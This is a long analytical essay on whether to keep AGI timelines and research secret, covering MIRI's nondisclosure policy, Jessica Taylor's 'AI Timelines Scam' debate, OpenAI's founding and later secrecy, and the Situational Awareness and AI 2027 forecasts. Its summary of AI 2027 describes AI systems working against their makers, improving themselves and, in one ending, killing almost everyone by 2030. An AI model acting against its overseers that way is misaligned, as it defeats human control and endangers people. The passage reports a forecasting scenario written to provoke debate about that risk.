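
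Outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI's policy kept anything dangerous from the world or only hid work that led nowhere. In late 2020 MIRI reported that the research it was protecting had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. More than four years after the policy began, one writer on a forum popular with the safety community worried that independent researchers were becoming ineffective because they could not see what the closed groups knew. The writer proposed a private space where people from several organisations could share results under confidentiality agreements. Someone who had suggested a similar plan had found that it did not solve the problems that any of the people he contacted were having.

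### A belief shared in confidence

There is much less evidence that people in the community hid their timelines. In 2025, during an online argument about Open Philanthropy's record, one participant recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts said they wanted to take short timelines seriously, but they demanded confidentiality because they feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that the risk was high.

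Their fear that listeners would take in the promise of AGI and miss the danger was reasonable, and in some race models this partial understanding does the most harm. But the fear does not show that nobody should say AGI is possible, because a speaker could respond to it either by staying silent or by putting more effort into explaining the danger.

This is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier, and the promise of confidentiality still prevented that person from naming the hosts or giving specifics. The participant also thought such confidentiality had significantly affected what Open Philanthropy believed and signalled. Others in the argument gave reasons to doubt that the funder was hiding its views more generally. Two months after ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy had published a report on how quickly AI might improve, and a cynic might suspect that it had waited until the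 subject was respectable. An engineer who had worked on the report replied that the basic model existed by December 2021, and that its author had spent the next year adding features, collecting feedback and testing the results.

Outsiders could still get the wrong impression without anyone hiding anything. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a median estimate of 2050 for "transformative AI". She defined this as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, which is a different test from matching skilled humans at cognitive work. A defender of Open Philanthropy later said that many of its staff had expected transformative AI sooner, and believed that most of its AI safety money went towards scenarios with shorter timelines. This can be sensible, since there is less time to prepare if AGI comes early. But somebody who read only the 2050 estimate would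 not have known how seriously the funder took earlier dates.

Publication did not persuade everyone. Cotra predicted that by 2025 a developer would spend $1 billion on the computation to train a single model. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, still expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the most expensive of 2050 to cost $300 million. The 2018 hosts may have overestimated how readily people would believe them.

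Yudkowsky made little effort to hide what he expected. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that AGI might still take surprisingly long, and that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten. He disliked exchanging precise dates because he thought them worthless, not because he wanted to keep his views secret. He compared the habit to trading astrological signs, and essentially told Cotra that neither of them knew.

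People who keep a belief in short timelines private may also profit from it. In the 2025 argument, a participant noted that Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually high returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. Nothing suggests that the hosts of the 2018 talk wanted confidentiality for this reason. But an investor who expects AGI soon profits most if other investors reach the same view later, so outsiders can fairly ask for more than an assurance that the silence is for their own good.

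### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, raised a related objection in her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She worried about people who announced that AGI was near but kept their reasons private. Such predictions attract money and attention, so people have an incentive to make them whether or not they are true. One critic summarised a survey that Taylor cited as finding that 73 per cent of technology executives expected the singularity, a point at which machines transform civilisation, within ten years.

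Taylor also described conversations she had been part of in which people feared that others, such as DeepMind or China, would develop AGI soon and carelessly. They concluded that their own side had to build it first, and that they should discuss strategy in private so that the others would not get the wrong ideas. Taylor thought these claims generally rested on scary stories and little evidence.

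Secrecy makes claims like these impossible to check. Suppose a researcher tells a donor that AGI is ten years away, that the research needs money now, and that the evidence is too dangerous to share. A researcher with excellent evidence would say this, but so would one who had sincerely persuaded himself without any. The donor cannot tell which one he is dealing with, and if he pays, either researcher will probably become more confident.

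Taylor accepted that there are often good reasons to keep technical details of a dangerous technology secret, but she objected to secrecy about strategy. In the discussion under her essay, she argued that anyone who wants this secrecy must think the public should have better beliefs about AI strategy, worse ones, or exactly the ones it has. If the beliefs should be better, open discussion will help on the whole, even if a few discussions do harm. If someone wants them to be worse, the public has reason to suspect that he is not acting in its interest. By "the public" she meant people who would take an interest in the ideas, not the population at large. She was therefore defending the ability of informed outsiders to check an argument before they act on it, which is narrower than a voter's right to know.

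The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected first to the word "scam". He thought Taylor was using it for honest people whose reasoning was unconsciously biased, and that she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he meant only that she was biased in this way. Taylor answered that she did not know how aware Bernie Madoff was that he was lying to his investors, but that he had certainly run a pyramid scheme. Another commenter added that Charles Ponzi had begun with a plausible business idea and may have been desperately trying to believe in it long after it had failed.

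Alexander's more important objection was that bias runs in both directions. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about how soon AGI would arrive. But most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and he thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. Another participant replied that nonprofits and universities have incentives too, because a technology with great opportunities and great risks is good advertising for people who sell advice.

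Another commenter argued that most AI researchers instead tended to say that AGI was distant. The commenter said many of them remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, and thought this position more respectable. The commenter cited public statements of this kind by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks. Taylor agreed that there was also pressure to hold mainstream opinions, which then meant medium or long timelines.

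Alexander was right that listing incentives could not settle when AGI would arrive, since both sides had incentives to be wrong. But this doesn't answer Taylor's complaint about secrecy, because if neither side's motives make it trustworthy, outsiders need to see both sides' evidence.

### What Alice could not say

Vaniver, a MIRI employee who wrote under that name and stressed that he was speaking only for himself, thought physicists had been sensible to keep quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible. He then imagined a researcher who expects AGI soon because technologies X and Y would fit together neatly. If the researcher says so, somebody is more likely to combine them. In a case like this, the researcher can't explain the short timeline without hinting at how to build AGI. Vaniver admitted that a researcher who stays silent would also miss the chance to hear from others who might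 already have tried combining X with Y and found that it did not work.

He also pointed out that secrecy can distort a public argument. Suppose Alice avoids discussing biological weapons because terrorists might take an interest. Somebody who thinks her fears are overblown then publishes an essay arguing that such weapons are very hard to use and that countermeasures are a waste of money. Alice could prove him wrong by explaining how to kill thousands of people, but she thinks it less harmful to let his mistake stand. Vaniver saw the same problem in Taylor's essay. Taylor had written that she would have published something substantially different, or nothing at all, if she had found merit in the technical arguments that AGI was likely to come soon. If people who find those arguments strong keep quiet, readers will mostly see the case for long timelines.

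A commenter with no connection to MIRI went further, and imagined an AI researcher, also called Alice, who could not even explain why a topic was dangerous without revealing the dangerous part. If everyone then assumed she was lying or rationalising, the commenter argued, they would be punishing her for knowing something. The pressure to justify herself might also make her avoid certain research, one of the problems MIRI had hoped to solve with its policy.

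Taylor thought Alice had other options. She could make an abstract argument, cite historical cases or discuss a hypothetical example. She could also confide in Carol, whom both she and the doubtful Bob trusted, and Carol could tell Bob how dangerous the information was. If Alice would do none of this, Taylor thought she should accept the damage to her reputation, even though there was a small chance that she was right. Taylor suspected cliques more than outright selfishness.

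A trusted intermediary could check a secret claim without spreading it, much as an inspector could for rival firms. A sceptic asked whether such people existed, since a reputation for being trustworthy often rests on private impressions, such as those of someone who has met the person and found her sensible. The reply was that the two sides needed only a person they both trusted, not a universal arbiter. That may be enough for two researchers, or for a researcher and a donor. It would not work for a whole country, because citizens cannot each find a mutual friend and would have to rely on an institution, such as a regulator or a parliamentary committee.

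Another participant proposed a simpler compromise. Researchers could publish their probabilities and say roughly how much they relied on technical ideas they would not share and how much on general evidence they would share. A researcher might, for example, give a 25 per cent chance of AGI within ten years and attribute half of that judgement to undisclosed ideas. Readers could then examine the public evidence and decide how much to trust the rest. The participant thought that a shortage of good public discussion made safety researchers more likely to be wrong, wasted time as people worked out the same arguments separately, made cooperation harder and damaged the field's credibility. The participant also noted that predictions about AGI are usually wrong, and that a competitor learns little from a wrong prediction. Vaniver mostly agreed.

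This compromise would protect the combination of X and Y. It would not have satisfied the hosts of the 2018 talk, because they wanted to withhold the probability itself. But a published probability would clear up some confusion about "short timelines" by showing whether people thought AGI within ten years was the most likely outcome or only worth preparing for. Some people planned for it without thinking it was the most likely outcome, much as Vaniver observed that he might take action over a 5 per cent chance of having Lyme disease.

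Participants also disagreed about whether anyone could discuss strategy without revealing technical facts. One recalled that the American government had justified the Space Shuttle with savings that did not add up, so Soviet officials concluded that it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready for it. They were wrong, unlike Georgy Flerov, who inferred a secret from missing physics papers in 1942. Vague or misleading explanations can therefore start a race even when nobody has anything to hide, which supports Taylor's view.

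Vaniver gave one reason people might hesitate even to admit they were keeping quiet. A student who hopes to work in government may want to hide an unpopular opinion, but saying "I am hiding my views on this" reveals that there is something to hide. The admission is less awkward once many people follow the same practice, but somebody has to argue for the practice first. MIRI had done so for its research in 2018, and nobody did the equivalent for timelines.

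Six years later, one participant returned to the 2019 discussion and admitted to having badly underestimated AI's practical and economic impact. Whatever their incentives, the people promoting AI had been right that the world was underrating it, although "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what they foresaw. Progress since 2019 has made short timelines look far more plausible than Taylor thought they were, and it should make people wary of dismissing a forecast because the forecaster stands to gain from it. But it does not show that the secret reasons were good, and outsiders still cannot tell whether someone had a strong private argument in 2019 or was lucky.

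### From private research to a public campaign

Other organisations went on restricting research after the dispute. Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety, published an infohazard policy in July 2022 that divided its projects into secret, private and public. Only specific individuals could know about a secret project, while a private one could be shared within chosen groups. Like MIRI, Conjecture wanted to avoid helping others build AGI faster, and its leaders spoke openly about expecting AGI soon.

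By then MIRI was losing confidence in its approach. In 2018 Soares had explained that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone, because most AGI safety effort already went into some form of outreach and MIRI was better suited to research. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now thought alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree to stop the development of AI smarter than humans until somebody knew how to make it safe.

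Such an agreement would need support from officials and voters who had never read a technical paper about AGI. The old worry about attracting competitors was also much weaker, because ChatGPT had made AI famous and several large companies were already trying to build AGI. MIRI could now do more to alert people who might want to stop those companies than to increase the interest of people who wanted to build AGI.

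In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It disclosed no research results, so it was consistent with the reasoning behind the 2018 policy. The hosts of the private talk had worried that people would conclude only that AI was important, and the book's title leaves little room for that misunderstanding. The warning in the title also does not depend on a particular date.

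Yudkowsky and Soares openly described the attractions of the technology. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky recalls that he spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible before he recognised that making it safe would take separate work. He and Soares write that never creating minds smarter than our own would be a great tragedy, but that rushing would destroy the benefits. A reader who shares their hopes but doubts their warning might still decide to build the technology.

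*MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* admits that the organisation had never tried anything like the book and its publicity before, and suggests that donors could use them to judge, a little, how well it handled unfamiliar projects. Donors could at least read the book, whereas those who paid for the private research in 2018 had to take most of it on trust.

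## OpenAI, 2014 to 2023: did warnings about AGI help start the race?

Advocates of silence fear that talk of AGI attracts people who want to build it, and the founding of OpenAI is their best historical example. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both read the leading book on the dangers of advanced AI and had said publicly that those dangers worried them. In December 2015 they launched OpenAI to build AGI.

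### How the warnings reached the founders

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that machines might one day far exceed human intelligence and that this could easily end in catastrophe. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, praised it on his blog early in 2015. He thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a phrase that Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* notes that both men met Bostrom at least once that year.

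Musk was also worried about DeepMind, a London company that had set out in 2010 to build AGI. He had invested in it before Google bought it in 2014. People who warned about AGI had helped DeepMind get started. Konstantinou reports in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Shane Legg, one of its founders, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the financier Peter Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel invested $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first major investor.

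Musk later testified that conversations with Google co-founder Larry Page helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. He said that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. The testimony, reported in Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), is Musk's own account of a private conversation, and he had a stake in the outcome of the lawsuit in which he gave it.

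### "Someone other than Google"

The same lawsuit, Musk's against Altman and OpenAI, made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. Both sides had reasons to be selective about which emails they released. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits, so the verdict does not settle what the founders intended.

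Altman proposed the project to Musk on May 25, 2015. He had concluded that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

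A warning about AGI can produce a competitor even when the listener understands all of it. The hosts of the private talk in 2018 worried about listeners who would miss the danger, but Altman and Musk had heard about the danger and believed in it. They still decided to build AGI, because they thought nobody could stop it from being built and did not trust the leading company. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. In terms of the 2013 race model, OpenAI added another team to the race, one with strong enmity towards the leader.

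The founders also used publicity to compete. Musk wanted the launch announcement to appeal to ordinary readers because he saw a lot of value in having the public root for OpenAI. He also insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment, since $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. By OpenAI's later account, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and its other donors gave over $90 million.

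On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing massive counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each the next day. But its main attraction was its goal. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), Altman recalls that the pitch was "just come build AGI", and that it worked because saying so was heretical, which put off nearly everyone except the talented, original people he wanted. This is good evidence that open talk of feasibility speeds up development, since the pitch helped to gather the few people who could do the work.

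### From openness to secrecy

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. In a draft of the announcement's opening, Musk had described the underlying philosophy as spreading AI technology as broadly as possible. The founders had been less absolute in private. Altman had written in June of an ongoing conversation about what to open-source, and in November he had proposed requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

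Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the archive warned Musk that openness might make the world less safe, and pointed to Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the worry that, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and AI improves very suddenly at some point, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. Musk agreed with Sutskever within minutes.

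OpenAI disclosed part of this plan. In March 2016 its co-founder Greg Brockman drafted a reply to a fact checker from *Wired*, saying that OpenAI gave its research away for now but might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology later. He did not mention recruitment, and readers of OpenAI's public statements could have learned that its openness was conditional, but not that it was partly a way to hire people.

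Publishing did help competitors. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk, apparently with some pride, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to get its latest results. OpenAI was learning from its rivals too. In 2016 Sutskever had written that large computer clusters mattered less than good ideas. By mid-2017 he thought the minimum cluster size needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times, citing recent experiments by Google and Facebook. He wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and believed AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

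A nonprofit could not easily raise that kind of money. When China's plans to lead the world in AI made the news that July, Musk wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project. The founders then fell out over who would control OpenAI. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives, who had founded the laboratory to stop a single company from controlling the technology, worried in 2017 that Musk "could become a dictator". Musk left in February 2018, after telling his colleagues in an email quoted by Entrepreneur that only Tesla, his car company, could hope to rival Google.

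OpenAI published a charter that April. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a lower standard than matching skilled humans at essentially all cognitive work. The company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. It also said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. The charter made most of Sutskever's 2016 plan public before OpenAI had much to hide, which came fairly close to meeting the publicity principle. However, it did not give commercial competition as a reason for secrecy.

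In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy in August, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, so the delay had held up capable imitators for about six months. Some researchers dismissed the announcement as a publicity stunt, and OpenAI's warning did draw attention to the model.

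OpenAI created a profit-making arm that year and took $1 billion from Microsoft. When it published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or methods, citing both "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such models. Sutskever told a reporter that competition was the more important reason for the time being, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly.

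Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept quiet for safety or to protect its lead, because it would have withheld the same details for either reason. OpenAI had shared its work while that helped it to hire, and stopped when it had a lead to protect, as a company with no interest in safety might have done. But Sutskever had predicted the change on safety grounds seven years earlier, before OpenAI had any lead. In any case, OpenAI hid only how it built GPT-4. It promoted the model's exam results in the GPT-4 report, so rivals still learned what was possible.

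### GPT-3 and ChatGPT as proofs

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, was probably the most informative of these demonstrations. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. The design was otherwise much the same, but it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. This was strong evidence that a developer could get much more capable AI mainly by making existing models bigger, which any company with enough money could try.

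Several did, and the first models of similar size appeared within a year:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion | April 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | August 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 |
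| OPT | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 |

Size is a poor guide to quality, and some of these models were weaker than GPT-3. Meta designed its model to replicate GPT-3. DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, so the public dates can make the followers look slower than they were. Not every developer got the idea of building a larger model from GPT-3. Companies had been enlarging their models for some time, and Microsoft had announced one with 17 billion parameters in February 2020.

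OpenAI opened limited access to GPT-3 only two weeks after publishing the paper, so it is hard to tell whether the paper or the product persuaded these developers. A commenter on *Sam Altman and Ezra Klein on the AI Revolution* recalls that many language researchers read the paper and dismissed it snidely before they could try the model. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a written result was less convincing than a system people could use. For a developer who was already convinced, though, the paper was more useful than access to the model, because it explained how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.

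Other companies responded much faster to ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and according to Konstantinou it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December, Microsoft agreed to invest billions more in January, and Google and the Chinese company Baidu both announced competing chatbots in February. They could move this quickly because they already had the technology. Google had demonstrated a conversational model in 2021 but had not released it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, had trained its first Claude model by mid-2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. It released Claude in March 2023.

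The leading laboratories therefore learned little from ChatGPT about what was technically possible, but their executives saw that huge numbers of people wanted the technology and that a competitor might take the market. By 2024, all of Altman's competitors had embraced his belief in releasing AI quickly and widely, according to Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024).

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4, it asked forecasters how to make the launch less likely to speed up AI development elsewhere. They recommended waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI reported this advice in a safety document published with GPT-4, but added that quiet publicity had limited value when anyone could easily try a model's new abilities. If that is right, a company cannot release a powerful product without revealing that it can be built.

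### Did the safety advocates speed things up?

In February 2023, while companies were rushing to compete with ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the full message. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. DT Next's *DoomsdAI* recounts that Altman also suggested Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

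Altman was teasing a critic, and he stood to benefit from sharing the responsibility with others. The story of Thiel's investment is good evidence for his claim about DeepMind, but his claim about OpenAI has less support. The founding emails of 2015 do not mention Yudkowsky, who believed as late as December 2022 that he and Altman had never met. Yudkowsky may have influenced OpenAI mostly indirectly, through Bostrom's book, which drew on his ideas.

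In an interview later that month, Yudkowsky said he had hoped that powerful people were finally taking notice when Musk attended a conference on the risks of AI in 2015. The result was OpenAI, which he called nearly the worst possible response. He thought Musk had chosen openness so that his friends would stop calling him a Luddite, although the emails point much more clearly to fear of Google. Yudkowsky blamed the people who launched OpenAI, and gave himself and MIRI some credit for the world not walking into danger blindly. But he admitted that warnings can backfire. He expected the interview itself to do more harm than good, because it would inspire listeners to pursue clever ideas that would not work.

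The charge against safety advocates rests on more than Yudkowsky. Other people who feared AGI put money or talent into companies that were trying to build it. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on AI risk, was an early investor in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and then built one of its strongest competitors.

Some defenders answer that the race would have happened anyway. A commenter on *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* doubts that the company did much damage to cooperation, for roughly this reason. The commercial evidence supports them. In 2012, Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto showed that neural networks running on ordinary graphics processors could recognise images far better than older methods. Google and Facebook were soon hiring such researchers for reasons unrelated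 to AGI. In early 2016, Brockman listed one candidate earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and another earning about $765,000 at Google. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind every GPT model, in 2017. Computing was also getting cheaper, and Sutskever argued that year that simple ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only needed faster hardware.

Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have built a model like GPT-3, perhaps a few years later. It is less clear that anyone else would have spent so heavily on the bet that bigger models would lead to AGI. Google had more money, researchers and computers than OpenAI, but it kept its chatbot from the public until competition from ChatGPT pushed it to release one. DeepMind's earlier start is also weaker evidence that the race was inevitable than it seems, because Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find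 its first major investor. Warnings about AGI may well have brought the race forward by some years, though nobody can measure how many.

Other defenders accept that safety advocates helped OpenAI and DeepMind, but argue that the alternatives were worse, because financial firms or technology companies that had never thought about the danger might have led the field instead. Critics reply that many of OpenAI's safety researchers later left, some under exit agreements that discouraged them from criticising the company, and that these researchers could have worked at DeepMind from the start.

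A commenter on *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech* argues, more cynically, that Altman talked about extinction to attract money and staff and stopped when he no longer needed to. Another participant guesses that Altman believed what he was saying in 2015. Even if the cynic is right, the warnings still helped OpenAI by giving it a pitch that investors and researchers found convincing.

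These events are better evidence against encouraging potential builders than against informing the public. Anyone could buy Bostrom's book, but much of what followed happened in private. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel at a party, Musk argued with Page in person, and Altman proposed OpenAI by email. A rule against discussing AGI in public would not have covered any of these conversations. It would mainly have affected people who could not have founded a laboratory, including voters who might have wanted to regulate one. In June 2015 Altman was preparing a public letter on AI regulation, and he told Musk that they should hold it back until their own project was under way.

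## Public forecasts of AGI, 2024 to 2026, and what followed them

In 2015 hardly anyone respectable said they meant to build AGI, so OpenAI attracted recruits by saying that it did. Two of its former employees later argued to the public, in detail, that somebody might build AGI by about 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner did so in a long essay in June 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in a scenario in April 2025. Neither work explained how to build AGI, but both contained the kind of information that advocates of silence had wanted to withhold. What followed is therefore evidence about whether those advocates' fears were justified, although nobody can know what would have happened without the forecasts.

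### "Situational Awareness"

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. Two months later, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He said he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

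He extrapolated from existing trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together these made a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. A similar period had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student, so he expected another jump of that size by 2027. He also expected gains from turning chatbots into agents that could work on their own. Hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI, he argued, could then automate AI research and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

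In the rest of the essay, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, that the "free world" had to get it before China, and that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He complained that the leading laboratories were practically handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore wanted more publicity about whether AGI was feasible and much more secrecy about how to build it. The American government attempted the same division with the Smyth Report in 1945.

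Leopold Aschenbrenner believed that only a few hundred people understood what was coming. His intended readers included investors, since he announced his essay "Situational Awareness" on his own site with the words "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." That same month, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) already described him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI.

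### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates most of its programming by early 2027. China steals its best model, which tightens the race. Over the rest of the year, AI systems take over the company's research and improve themselves until they far surpass humans at everything. When signs appear that the AI is working against its makers, an employee leaks them to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months and, with some luck, keep control.

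The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The group said that the scenario was a prediction, not a recommendation, and that they hoped to "spark a broad conversation" about where AI was heading. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a concrete story feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument and gives critics something definite to disagree with. The scenario drew attention at roughly the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

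*AI 2027* centred its story on danger, whereas Aschenbrenner's essay called controlling superhuman AI an unsolved but solvable problem and gave at least as much weight to beating China. If the hosts of the private 2018 talk were right to worry about readers who would see only the opportunity, his essay was the riskier of the two.

### How the dates look at the end of 2026

When work on AI 2027 began, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving, was 2027. It slipped to 2028 before publication. Lifland says that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The team still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, or close to it. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10 per cent chance in each of the next several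 years. The most likely year would then be 2027, but the total would not reach 50 per cent until the end of 2030.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two lead forecasters' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than matching skilled humans.

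| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model. He credits outside critics, including Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal, with finding some of the faults. Jessica Taylor had argued in 2019 that people who kept their reasons for short timelines private could not be checked. In this case the reasons were public, and one forecast moved by up to two years after outsiders checked them.

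In 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, found that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in the scenario. At 75 per cent of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

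The update also gives a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. It defines "uplift" as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. If uplift was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

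Two of the scenario's failed predictions bear on the case for silence. The scenario predicted that China's leader would nationalise AI research in mid-2026, after officials decided they could no longer ignore the race to AGI. In August, Kokotajlo's group saw no sign that anything like this had happened. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public mind. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress, though they thought AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A widely read forecast of AGI had apparently not set off a Chinese crash programme or drawn as much public attention as the group expected.

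Aschenbrenner went into investing, and others have checked the forecasts in his essay. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where looser export controls and commercial deals contradicted Aschenbrenner's expectation that governments would lock the technology down. The date he gave for AGI is still a year away. In November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027 because AI was speeding up AI research.

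### Washington reads the forecasts

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in its annual report, and it included proposals for multi-year government contracts with AI companies and priority access to supplies. The journalist Garrison Lovely found little evidence in the report that China was racing to build AGI. The Americans had similarly known little about Germany's bomb programme.

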